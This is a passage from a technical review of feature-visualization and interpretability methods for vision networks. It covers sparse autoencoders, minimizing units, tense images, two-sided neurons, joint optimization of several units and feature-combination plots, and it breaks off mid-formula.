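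*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), another study by the same group, does compare neurons with directions found by sparse autoencoders and similar methods, using experiments with people. Its tests on convolutional networks showed that looking only at neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about sparse autoencoders in vision in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three networks and three sets of images, for 27 combinations in total. The autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations. To measure interpretability, they had a language model read descriptions of image patches along with a latent's activation on each patch, write an explanation of the latent,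 and use that explanation to predict its activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the combinations.

Accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee latents that are easy to explain. But the language model saw only short verbal descriptions of the patches, which leave out a lot of visual detail, and this may account for some of the low scores. The study didn't test neurons either. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that their measure didn't correlate with the similarity score that Pach and colleagues used. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether a set of directions is interpretable just because they measure it differently.

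The question would be easier to settle if researchers knew which features a network used. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features and tested four types of autoencoder on it. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

They also tested autoencoders on real activations, comparing fully trained ones with versions in which either the directions or the patterns of activation were partly or wholly random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They did almost as well at predicting properties of the input from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly better at changing the network's behaviour in a targeted way (0.73 against 0.72). As with the random directions tested in 2013, a latent that looks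 meaningful may not be a direction that the network uses.

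## What does minimizing a unit show?

Optimization can target the opposite of any direction in activation space. For a single unit, this means minimizing its activation, which is the same as maximizing the activation multiplied by −1. *Feature Visualization* mentions this as a way to get a second example from optimization, which otherwise gives only a very positive example.

### Reading the value before ReLU

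Let $z$ be a unit's value before ReLU, so that its output is $\max(z, 0)$. The output has a slope of 1 where $z$ is positive and 0 where $z$ is negative. If the starting image gives $z = 2$, minimizing the output lowers it to zero and then stops, because small changes to the image no longer affect it. If the starting image gives $z = -1$, the image doesn't change. Images with $z = -0.1$ and $z = -50$ are equally good solutions because both give an output of zero, so the result may be a nearly blank picture that doesn't activate the unit.

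Vogt, in seminar slides on feature visualization, uses the value before ReLU for negative objectives. That value still has a gradient when the unit is off, and it distinguishes an image that lacks what the unit detects from one that contains something the unit weights negatively.

### Opposites in early layers

In the first layer, a unit's value before ReLU is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. As in the two-pixel example, maximizing it gives a scaled copy of the weights, and minimizing it gives the same copy with every sign flipped. If pixel values are measured from grey, flipping the signs swaps light and dark and turns each colour into its complement. In the first layer of InceptionV1, minimizing a unit gives much the same pattern as maximizing it, with the colours reversed.

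The symmetry ends after the first ReLU. A unit in a later layer computes

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j h_j, \qquad h_j \ge 0$$

where the $h_j$ are its inputs from the layer before, the $w_j$ are its weights and $b$ is a constant. The inputs can't be negative, so the optimization can't simply reverse them. It maximizes $z$ by activating the inputs with positive weights and minimizes $z$ by activating the inputs with negative weights. The two pictures therefore show two different sets of inputs, and they look like opposites only if those sets detect opposite things.

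Channel 379 of InceptionV1's module 3b responds to curves of one orientation, and minimizing a curve detector like this produces curves that face the other way. In photographs, the patches with the highest values likewise contain curves like those in the maximized picture, patches with values near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, and the patches with the lowest values contain curves turned more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. The minimized picture is useful here because it suggests that the channel compares orientations rather than responding to any curved line.

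In later layers the connection is much less clear. *7.1 Learned Features* shows unit 484 of module 4d, which produces wheels when maximized and something with eyes when minimized. The second picture is evidence that eye-like patterns lower the unit's value, but it doesn't show why. Eyes may lower it because they are also round and a wheel detector has to distinguish them from wheels, but it would be just as easy to invent a reason if the picture had shown fur or windows.

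### Can people recognize what inhibits a direction?

Hamblin and colleagues also used their experiment with cluster centres to test whether people can recognize a theme at the low end of a direction. The 48 participants judged 15 directions from each of the three layers. They had to choose both the most exciting and the most inhibiting of nine images, so a random guess at either would be right one time in nine.

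Only the most exciting image was predictable at every layer. A low score on a direction therefore doesn't reliably correspond to something a person can see in the image, even when a high score on the same direction does.

But the choice of directions may have made the difference larger. K-means places each centre in the middle of a group of similar activations, so images near the top of its ranking are likely to resemble one another, but it doesn't ensure that such a group exists at the other end. Single units might do better, particularly in early layers, where the curve detectors have a clear negative side. The test also used existing images, so it doesn't directly measure how well people would understand optimized ones.

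### When inhibition changes the output

Hamblin and colleagues also have a more basic objection to minimal images. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so −1 and −100 have the same effect on later layers. Inhibition affects the network only where it cancels excitation that would otherwise have activated the unit.

To see this, split the weighted sum into its positive and negative contributions:

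$$E = \sum_j \max(w_j h_j, 0), \qquad I = \sum_j \max(-w_j h_j, 0), \qquad z = b + E - I$$

Suppose an invented wheel detector with $b = 0$ receives these amounts of excitation and inhibition from four images:

| Image | Excitation $E$ | Inhibition $I$ | $z$ | Output | Output without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sky | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Face | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
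| Wheel beside a face | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 |

Minimizing $z$ selects the face, but removing all inhibition from that image would leave the output at zero. Inhibition affects the rest of the network only in the last image. That image has the same $z$ as the sky, so it would rank in the middle, and a researcher who looked only at the highest and lowest values of $z$ would miss it.

Hamblin and colleagues call images like the last one, which both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature, *maximally tense images*. One simple way to find it among the four is to rank them by the smaller of $E$ and $I$, which is 8 for the wheel beside a face and 0 for the others.

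A tense image is hard to interpret by eye because it contains the causes of both excitation and inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues separate them with attribution, which estimates how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the target. If the earlier layer comes directly before the target, the contributions are the products $w_j h_j$. They split the attribution into a positive and a negative part and make an image from each. For the wheel beside a face, the first image should show the wheel and the second the face. They also arrange many such attributions in an atlas, similar to an activation atlas, to show the different ways images excite and inhibit one feature.

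The negative part of a tense photograph shows what kept the unit off when it would otherwise have been on. Minimizing the unit is broader, because the resulting image shows what would lower the unit's value the most, even if that content never occurs together with something that excites the unit.

Superposition complicates the method, because overlapping features produce the same pattern of large positive and negative contributions. In the earlier example, the detector for the first feature had the weights $(1, -0.75)$, and an image that contained only the second feature had the activation $(6, 8)$, so the two channels contribute 6 and −6 to the detector. The image contains nothing of the first feature, and the second feature doesn't inhibit the detector, even though the contributions look like tension. The negative weight only cancels the overlap that comes from sharing channels. Adding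 up contributions by feature instead of by channel would give the correct answer of zero, but a researcher would have to know the features already.

### Units that detect an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, argue for looking at the images that minimize a unit's activation. They say a unit *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit must have a negative weight on something that detects the concept, plus some excitation that activates the unit when the concept is missing. This excitation can come from a second concept, so the unit might detect "wheel and no face".

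Maximizing this unit would produce a picture of a wheel. The picture would contain no face, but it would also contain no boats or flowers, so a viewer couldn't tell which of these absences mattered. Hesse and colleagues therefore propose "feature visualization through minimization" to complement the usual pictures. They read the unit's value before the activation function because, after ReLU, a concept that suppresses the unit is indistinguishable from one that has no effect on it.

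Hesse and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network they built by hand after a model of motion detection in flies. One of its outputs subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, which lets it tell an object moving to the right from a looming predator, whose outline spreads in several directions at once. The other output averages the two motions. The frames that most activate the first output don't reveal that leftward motion lowers it, but minimizing the output does. Since they designed the network to have this property, the experiment shows that the method can find an encoded absence but not how often trained networks contain one. They also report that ImageNet classifiers use the absence of concepts, and that accounting for this can improve methods for removing a classifier's biases.

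This can be reconciled with the objection from Hamblin and colleagues. A unit that detects "wheel and no face" is useful to the network because of images that contain both a wheel and a face, which are the tense ones. Minimizing the unit is a quick way to find a candidate for the inhibiting concept. To check the candidate, one could paste it into photographs that activate the unit and measure whether the output after ReLU falls.

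The negative side also matters more when a unit is active more often. Channel 379 is above zero for only about 11% of image patches, and its mean value before ReLU is about −200, so ReLU removes most of the differences among its low values. For a unit that is positive on most images, the same inhibition would lower its output from, say, 5 to 2, and later layers could use the difference.

### Activation functions that keep negative values

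Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, don't use ReLU. Two common replacements are GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Both let some negative values through:

| $z$ | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
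| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −10 | 0 | about 0 | −0.0005 |

This weakens the objection to minimal images only a little. The outputs never fall below about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU, and both functions map strongly negative values to almost zero, much as ReLU maps them to zero. Minimizing a unit after GELU also drives $z$ only to about −0.75, where the output is lowest, so the picture would show something that inhibits the unit slightly. To find what inhibits it most, a researcher still has to minimize the value before the activation function.

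### Class logits

No ReLU follows a classifier's logits, so their negative values affect the output. Lowering one logit by 1 while the others stay constant divides the odds of that class by about 2.7, however low the logit already is. An image that minimizes a logit therefore shows what the network uses as evidence against the class.

Hesse and colleagues expect such evidence to matter most when classes are similar. A network can recognize an Irish setter by the presence of a setter's snout and the absence of a Sussex spaniel's snout. But minimizing the "Irish setter" logit may not reveal the role of the spaniel's snout. Suppose a photograph of a spaniel contributes 6 to the logit through features that the two breeds share and −5 through its snout, for a total of 1, while a photograph of a truck contributes only −3, through its wheels. Minimization would then favor the truck. The spaniel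 is a tense image for this class, and splitting its attribution would reveal the snout. Maximizing the spaniel logit minus the setter logit would be another way to look for it.

As with maximization, the search can also change the target's logit by shifting all the class logits together. Subtracting their mean from the target's logit prevents this.

### Directions with two meaningful ends

Some directions may represent a contrast, with something different at each end. Most sparse autoencoders can't describe such a direction with a single latent, because their latents can't be negative. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that this splits concepts such as male and female into two latents or loses one of them. A common design, TopK, keeps only the $k$ highest latents for each input. The paper's alternative keeps the $k$ latents furthest from zero, along with their signs. If four latents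 have the values 4, −6, 1 and −0.5 and $k$ is 2, TopK keeps 4 and 1, while the alternative keeps 4 and −6.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on four language models. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The signed version also reconstructed the models' activations more accurately than TopK did. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar argument for a latent that can be active in either direction, because two one-sided latents use twice as much of the dictionary as one two-sided latent.

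If vision models have many such directions, a picture of one end would describe only half of what the latent represents, and the natural solution would be to make a picture of each end. The evidence from language models shows that a negative value isn't always just the absence of a positive one, especially in a residual stream, where no ReLU cuts off the negative end. It doesn't establish that vision models have many such directions.

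### Two-sided neurons in visual cortex

Neuroscientists have recently found that many neurons in the visual cortex are also two-sided. Franke and Karantzas, in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, describe neurons whose responses range from suppression by one visual feature to excitation by another. They find such neurons in more than one species, and the two features often differ in kind rather than being simple inverses. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, but these neurons have a raised baseline rate, so an image can lower their firing as well as raise it.

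*A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) measured the skewness of neurons' responses to natural images in V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex that responds to textures, shapes and colours. A skewness near 0 means the distribution has a tail on both sides, and a skewness near 2 means it has only one. The median was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, compared with 2.06 for units in a middle layer of a ResNet-50 and 4.43 in a late layer. Some of this gap comes from ReLU, which had removed the lower tail of the network units' responses before they were measured.

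To test whether the lower tail reflects real preferences, Gondur and colleagues trained a model of each neuron and used it to search 500,000 photographs for the ten that should excite the neuron most and the ten that should excite it least. They showed these photographs to the monkeys. The typical response to the least exciting ones was lower than about 94% of responses to random photographs. It was also lower than the response to a blank grey screen, so these images do more than fail to excite the neuron.

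The images that suppress a V4 neuron seem to have little to do with those that excite it. Neurons that preferred similar images usually had different least-preferred ones. In a simulation of simple edge-detecting neurons, by contrast, the least-preferred orientation was always at right angles to the preferred one. This resembles the difference between early and late layers of InceptionV1, and suggests that an arbitrary-looking pair such as wheels and eyes isn't necessarily a fault of the visualization.

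But the negative side of a network's units seems less informative than that of V4 neurons. When Gondur and colleagues cut off the lower tail of the V4 model neurons' responses, object recognition needed 2.5 times as many neurons to reach the same accuracy. With ResNet-50 units read before ReLU, it needed 1.6 times as many. The lower tail of the network's units therefore carried some information about objects, although the network discards it. Seeing the least-preferred images helped human participants predict the responses of V4 model neurons but not those of ResNet-50 units.

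*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a follow-up that describes monkey neurons in words, uses both the most and the least exciting images for each neuron because the most exciting ones cover only half of the range. Before ranking photographs, it adjusts them all to the same overall strength within the neuron's receptive field, because some could otherwise rank at the bottom just for being faint. The same precaution would make sense for artificial units, at least when a researcher ranks photographs.

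Optimized images may be less reliable for minimizing a unit than for maximizing it. Gondur and colleagues found that optimized images and natural photographs excited real V4 neurons about equally well, but the photographs suppressed the neurons more strongly.

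## What appears when two units are maximized together?

To see how two units interact, a researcher can add their objectives and optimize a single image for the total. If $\bar{h}_1$ and $\bar{h}_2$ are the mean activations of two channels, the objective is

$$\bar{h}_1(x) + \bar{h}_2(x)$$

Maximizing the sum of two channels in the same layer is the same as maximizing a direction with a weight of 1 on each. If the channels are in different layers, the sum isn't a direction in either layer's activation space.

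In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produces a black and white mosaic. Olah and colleagues compare this to Word2Vec, a method that represents words as vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". This combination is easy because one unit mostly constrains the colours and the other mostly constrains the pattern. Two units that respond to different patterns are harder to combine because they have to share the same pixels.

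### Scores from separate and joint runs

The notebooks for Lucid give a rough idea of what this sharing costs. One Lucid notebook pairs a unit labelled "large fluffy" with one labelled "art", and two others pair the "art" unit with different partners:

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Total | Joint run | Joint as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Large fluffy" (4b, 111) and "art" (4a, 476) | 791 | 1,147 | 1,938 | 1,273 | 66% |
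| "Art" and 4a, 465 | 1,151 | 1,785 | 2,936 | 2,312 | 79% |
| "Art" and 4a, 460 | 1,281 | 1,673 | 2,954 | 2,155 | 73% |

The last joint score comes from a run that maximized three times the sum, so the table gives a third of the printed value. That run also adjusted pixels instead of frequency components, which probably lowered its score.

Some of the shortfall is noise. The "art" unit alone scored from 1,147 to 1,281 in four runs with similar settings. But when the Lucid notebook on interpolation gave units 476 and 460 an image each and optimized both images at once, the total score was 2,811, or 95% of the separate scores combined. Sharing one image therefore seems to lower the total by more than noise alone would explain.

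The joint score doesn't show how much each unit contributes. Assuming neither unit scored higher than it did when maximized alone, "art" scored between 482 and 1,147 on the first joint image, and "large fluffy" scored between 126 and 791. The image could be an even compromise, or it could be an ordinary "art" picture that happens to give "large fluffy" a value of 126. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measuring both activations separately on the joint image and on each single-unit image.

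The two patterns may also appear side by side instead of combining, as can happen with a direction averaged over all positions. Maximizing the sum of the two central neurons' activations would largely prevent this.

### When one unit dominates

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the unit with the larger gradient has more influence on every step. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), which describes a search over the internal code of an image generator, reports that adding a second unit's activation to the objective often let one unit dominate. To correct this, the method also encouraged the two activations to be similar.

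Suppose unit 1 can reach 100 and unit 2 can reach 400, and that the search can choose among four images. The rescaled columns divide each activation by that unit's best value:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Rescaled sum | Smaller rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 400 | **400** | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 200 | 260 | 1.10 | **0.50** |
| D | 90 | 100 | 190 | **1.15** | 0.25 |

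B has the highest plain sum, but it contains nothing of unit 1. Rescaling removes unit 2's advantage, and D then has the highest sum, but it still activates unit 2 at only a quarter of its best. C has the highest value when we maximize the smaller of the two rescaled activations, and it balances the two units most evenly of the four.

Encouraging similar activations can amount to the same thing as maximizing the smaller one. If the penalty is the absolute difference, then

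$$a_1 + a_2 - |a_1 - a_2| = 2 \min(a_1, a_2)$$

Without rescaling, though, this would pick D, where the raw values are 90 and 100. Aiming for similar raw values makes sense only if the units have similar ranges.

Lucent lets users multiply objectives as well as add them. The gradient of the product is $a_2 \nabla a_1 + a_1 \nabla a_2$, so the weaker unit's gradient gets the larger weight. Rescaling either unit only multiplies the product by a constant, so it doesn't change which image is best. In the example, C has the largest product. But two negative activations also have a positive product, so if the activations are read before ReLU, the search could end up suppressing both units.

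Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, maximized the smallest of several terms to make images on which two networks disagree. For example, network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. If $p_A(7)$ is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being present, the objective is

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7)\,\}$$

All four terms run from 0 to 1, so they need no rescaling. The second and fourth are needed because the networks could otherwise output both digits at once. An image scores high only if all four terms are high, and each step raises whichever term is lowest.

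For some pairs of digits, the search never reached the required score of 0.75. When both networks had only learned to map images to labels, many of the images that did reach it looked meaningless to people. The images were almost always recognizable digits when one of the networks instead classified an image by how well it could reconstruct or model it as each digit. So an image can strongly activate two units without showing a person anything about either.

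### Interpolating between two units

A series of images can show more than a single sum. Lucid uses the objective

$$(1 - w)\,\bar{h}_1(x) + w\,\bar{h}_2(x)$$

and makes one image for each of several values of $w$. With five images, the weights on the two units are 1 and 0, 0.75 and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 and 1. The notebook's example goes from the "art" unit to unit 460 of the same module. This is apparently the pair in Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization*, which describes the second unit as seeming to detect lizard eyes. In the second image of the series, the art pattern already includes round ovals.

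The weights don't specify how strongly each unit is expressed in the image. In the invented example above, with rescaled activations, the best images for the five pairs of weights are A, A, D, B and B. A weight of 0.25 on unit 2 doesn't change the best image, because any other image would lower unit 1's weighted activation by more than it would raise unit 2's. How gradually the images change across the series depends on how the two units trade off, so an abrupt change could be informative if it isn't just a result of where each search started.

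Independent searches start from different random noise, so an eye may appear in the top left of one image and the bottom right of the next. Lucid's notebook shows that this happens even across five runs of the same objective. These differences in layout are much larger than the ones caused by changing the weights, and hide them in an animation.

### Lining up the images

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) solves most of this problem by building every image from two parts:

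$$P^i = \sigma(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}})$$

Here $P^i$ is image $i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Each image has a unique part and a shared part, which is the same for all images and usually has a lower resolution. For six images of 128 × 128 pixels, Lucid's notebook adds shared grids 64, 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide, enlarged to full size. Two more grids, 16 and 8 pixels wide, change gradually from the first image to the last. The shared part roughly determines where things appear, and the unique parts add what each objective requires. In the notebook's example, a yellow swirl in one corner turns into an eye without moving.

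The article illustrates the effect with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that should each minimize $L(z) = (z^2 - 1)^2$. This function reaches its minimum of 0 at both 1 and −1. If $x$ starts at 0.5 and $y$ at −0.1, and each is optimized separately, $x$ ends at 1 and $y$ at −1 because each number moves to the solution on its own side of zero.

Now let $x = u + s$ and $y = v + s$, where $s$ is shared and starts at 0. The derivatives of $L$ at the two starting points are −1.5 and about 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, $u$ rises by 0.15 and $v$ falls by 0.04. The derivative for $s$ is the sum of the two, so $s$ rises by 0.11 and $y$ moves up to about −0.03. After the second step $y$ is about 0.08, and from there it goes to 1 as well, because the larger derivative for $x$ has moved $y$ to the same side through $s$.

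Sharing a part across the images does not change the objective. Each image's unique part can cancel the shared part, so any series of images that separate searches could produce is still possible, but the search is more likely to find a series that lines up. The smoothness of a series therefore comes partly from the method and is not evidence that the network represents a continuous range between "art" and "lizard eye".

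Lucid also has an alignment penalty, which does change the objective. It measures how far apart the activations of neighbouring images are at a chosen layer, and subtracts this distance from the score. Pairs of images further apart in the series count for less. The notebook applies the penalty at modules 3b and 4a.

The first image should depend only on the "art" unit, but the penalty also pushes it to resemble the second image, which has some weight on the eye unit. A round shape in the first image might therefore appear only because it makes the two images more alike. This is why the notebook calls the step a mostly aesthetic experiment. Lucent's documentation suggests that the penalty may be obsolete, since a shared part works quite well by itself. It seems better to leave the penalty out when studying the units.

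### Grids of pairs

Pairings among more than two units can be arranged in a grid, where each row and each column stands for one unit and each cell shows the image that maximizes the sum of the two units' activations. Lucid includes a notebook for making these grids, and the notebook for the 2017 article lists enough units for a 6 × 6 grid. The units on one side are "large fluffy", pointillist, brush stroke, wavy, frame and black-and-white, and those on the other are "art", lattices, arcs, "small fluffy", bird beaks and shoulders.

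A row of images in which one unit is paired with different partners shows what stays the same across the pairings. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* has two such rows, one for the class "brambling", a kind of finch, and one for "candles", each with about 30 partners. The paper suggests that these pairings can reveal new kinds of image that a unit prefers. "Prefers" may be too strong, because the partner also affected how each image looks. The images are better evidence of how much an image can change while still activating the "brambling" unit.

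A grid grows quickly. Ten units have 45 different pairs, and the 512 channels of module 4a have 130,816. It is also easy to misread without numbers, because a cell that looks just like its row's unit could mean that the units can't be combined or that one dominated the sum. Printing both activations under each picture would help distinguish these cases. (Testing systematically which pairs can be active together is a separate problem.)

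### Does the network use the pair?

A blend shows that one image can raise both activations, but not that the network ever combines them. The researcher chose the pair, and the objective would push the image toward a blend of any two units. The black and white mosaic would look the same whether or not any later unit detects black and white mosaics.

The network's weights are more direct evidence of whether it combines the two units. Units in the same layer have no weights between them, but a unit in the next layer may have large positive weights on both, so that each raises its activation. If the weights have opposite signs, one unit raises the later unit's activation and the other lowers it. If no later unit has a sizeable weight on both, the blend probably has no special role in the network.

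*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes ways of reading these connections. In a convolutional layer, the weights from one channel to another form a small grid with one number for each relative position. The sign of each number shows whether the first channel excites or inhibits the second, and its size shows how strongly. The numbers mean little unless the reader knows what the channels detect, so the paper labels each channel with a feature visualization.

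A joint image can miss how features are arranged, as their example of a car detector shows. For each position in the car detector's filter, they treated the weights on all the input channels as a direction and visualized it. The pictures showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. A sum of a window channel and a wheel channel doesn't specify any arrangement, so its picture could have the wheels on top.

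Weights can also be used to choose which units to combine. Six units in InceptionV1 detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Voss and colleagues factorized the weights between these units and an earlier layer, and found that two groups of earlier units, one detecting fine texture and the other coarse texture, accounted for much of the pattern. The fine-texture group combines its five main units with weights of 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. Because this weighted sum comes from the network's own weights, there is a better reason to visualize it than to visualize two units together just because their individual pictures look interesting.

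For units more than one layer apart, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights along the way and mostly ignore ReLU. This method showed that a black-and-white detector in module 3b detects an absence of colour at its centre. But it can hide a connection. Suppose fine texture on the left excites one intermediate unit with weight 1 and inhibits another with weight −1, and a boundary detector adds up both units. The multiplied weights sum to 1 − 1 = 0. With ReLU, a texture input of 1 gives intermediate outputs of 1 and 0, so the boundary detector's value is 1. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector.

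They also looked mainly at the largest weights, and they don't know how much the many small ones matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points to superposition as a further difficulty, because it makes a neuron's role depend on the context. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid some of these problems by training language models in which most weights are zero. The parts of these models that perform simple tasks often have only a few connections, and most of those are easy to interpret. But this doesn't make the weights of an ordinary image network easier to interpret.

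### Adding up the units behind one decision

A photograph can also determine which units go into a sum. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, published in December 2025, starts from a photograph and the class that a network assigns to it. It estimates how much each unit contributed to that class's logit, picks the six that contributed most, and makes an image that maximizes the sum of their activations. A model that compares images with text then finds short descriptions that match this image, such as "whisker spots" for a cat.

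To check the images, the researchers gave them back to the network and counted how often it assigned the original class. They did this for 1,000 photographs, using either the network's own units or the latents of a sparse autoencoder:

| Network | Own units | Autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 11% | 99% |
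| Vision transformer, trained with DINO | 8% | 89% |

Six of a convolutional network's own units are evidently enough to produce an image of the right class. The paper attributes the failure on transformers to their more entangled features, which fits the argument that the axes of a residual stream have no special meaning.

Negative activations may be another cause. When the class logit is a weighted sum of the units, the paper's method calculates a unit's contribution as its activation times its weight. A unit with an activation of −3 and a weight of −2 contributes +6, so it could be among the top six. But because its weight is negative, maximizing its activation would lower the logit. This can happen in a transformer but not in the final features of a ResNet, which are never negative.

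Getting the class right is also a fairly easy test, because the objective uses units that favour the class. The image should therefore favour it too, even if it misses what was particular about the photograph. For the ViT with an autoencoder, the new images kept the top class but lost much of the other information in the logits, whose average cosine similarity with those of the photographs was only 0.44, compared with 0.74 for the ResNet-50's own units. The sum also weights all six units equally, although one may have contributed far more than the others, and it doesn't prevent one from dominating.

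The method can examine two classes for the same photograph. In one example, a network misclassified a water snake as a stick insect. The image for "stick insect" matched the description "slender antennae", and the one for "water snake" matched "slithering through vegetation". The paper concludes that the network mistook twigs in the background for insect limbs. That is plausible, but the candidate descriptions came from models given the two class names, so the list was likely to include antennae whatever the network had detected.

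## Which combinations of units can an image produce?

Two units may rarely be active together because their features seldom appear together in the world, or because the network computes them in a way that prevents it. Few photographs contain both broccoli and an elephant, but a person easily recognizes a picture of an elephant made of broccoli. By contrast, if one unit computes $x$ and another computes $-x$, no image can make both positive. We can't tell which explanation applies from photographs alone, because the two units seldom activate together in either case.

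Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, search for each combination directly. (Hamblin also led the work on maximally tense images.)

### Sixty targets for each pair

They treated the activations of two InceptionV1 units as a point $(y_1, y_2)$ in a plane. A combination is then an angle $\theta$, with the target vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. At 0° the target is the first unit alone, at 45° it is both units equally, and at 225° it is both equally negative. For each pair, they optimized the dot-cosine objective with a power of 4 at 60 evenly spaced angles, using five random starts per angle. They also maximized each unit by itself and scaled its axis by the result, so a value of 1 is the highest activation that search reached.

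Maximizing a weighted sum of the two units can miss combinations that the dot-cosine objective finds. Suppose the only available images have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the weights add up to 1, the third image always scores 0.4 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more, so no such weights select the third image. With the dot-cosine objective aimed at 45°, the third image scores 0.57 and the others score 0.18.

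The resulting *feature-combination plot* shows the best activations for each angle, with the optimized images arranged around the outside. A grey cloud behind them shows the activations for ImageNet photographs. A red loop shows the average score of the five searches at each angle, and is closer to the centre where the searches do badly. Points far outside the cloud are combinations that the network can produce but the photographs don't.

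### Impossible, rare or merely competing

In the early layer conv2d2, the most negatively correlated pair of units responds to gratings (parallel stripes) of opposite orientations. Photographs rarely activate both units, and optimization had great difficulty producing an image that does. The loop collapses only in the quadrant where both values are positive.

A linear layer couldn't produce this lopsided result, because reversing an image there would reverse both activations (apart from constants). Inhibition between orientations could explain it. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of two earlier stripe detectors, which ReLU keeps at zero or above, and suppose that

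$$y_1 = a - k\,b, \qquad y_2 = b - k\,a$$

| Earlier outputs $(a, b)$ | Result for $k = 0.5$ | Result for $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −2) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1) |

With $k = 2$, the two values always add up to $-(a + b)$, so they can't both be positive. Every other combination of signs is possible.

Hamblin and colleagues point out that both units would pass through the next ReLU only in the missing quadrant. They suggest that the network learned to prevent a combination that would cause errors in later layers. They don't test this possibility, and each unit might simply need strong inhibition to ignore stripes of the wrong orientation.

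Other negatively correlated pairs show no such collapse. An image can activate both units in such a pair, so their negative correlation probably reflects which things appear together in photographs.

Two pairs with a correlation of zero also turned out to differ. In one, raising either unit lowered the other in proportion. In the other, the units reached almost any combination with little loss. Hamblin and colleagues describe the outer edge of each plot with a curve of the form $|y_1|^q + |y_2|^q = 1$, in which a higher $q$ means less competition:

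| $q$ | Value of each unit when both are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The linear case, $q = 1$, also explains how an interpolation between two units can jump. Every point on the edge has the same plain sum, so if one unit has even a slightly larger weight, the best image is the one for that unit alone.

### What a failed search leaves open

A single image that strongly activates both units proves that the combination is possible. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because gradient ascent can get stuck and all five starts share the same regularizers and image parameterization. A few photographs did activate both grating units, so at least weak combinations exist. Starting the search from those photographs would be a useful check. The weights can sometimes show whether a combination is possible, as in the example with $k = 2$, but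 this is harder in a real network, where the image affects the units through several layers.

Hamblin and colleagues show only a handful of pairs, chosen for their correlations, so it is unclear how common each pattern is.

### Raising one unit and holding the others down

With more than two units, a common aim is to activate one while keeping the activations of the rest low. The simplest objective is the target's activation minus the mean activation of the others. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, use this objective on a model that predicts brain activity from the activations of a video network. Maximizing the prediction for one brain region alone tended to raise the predictions for many regions, so they subtracted the mean prediction for the rest of the cortex.

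However, a mean can hide a strong response in one non-target area. The image for the visual area V3 had a predicted response of 0.179 in V3 and 0.251 in the neighbouring area V4. V4 covers only 180 of the model's roughly 20,000 points on the cortex, so its activity barely changes the mean.

A softmax objective penalizes the strongest rivals most. Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, use one for groups of neurons. If $\bar r_k$ is the mean response of group $k$, and there are $K$ groups, the objective for group $c$ is

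$$J_c = \log \frac{e^{\bar r_c/\tau}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{\bar r_k/\tau}}$$

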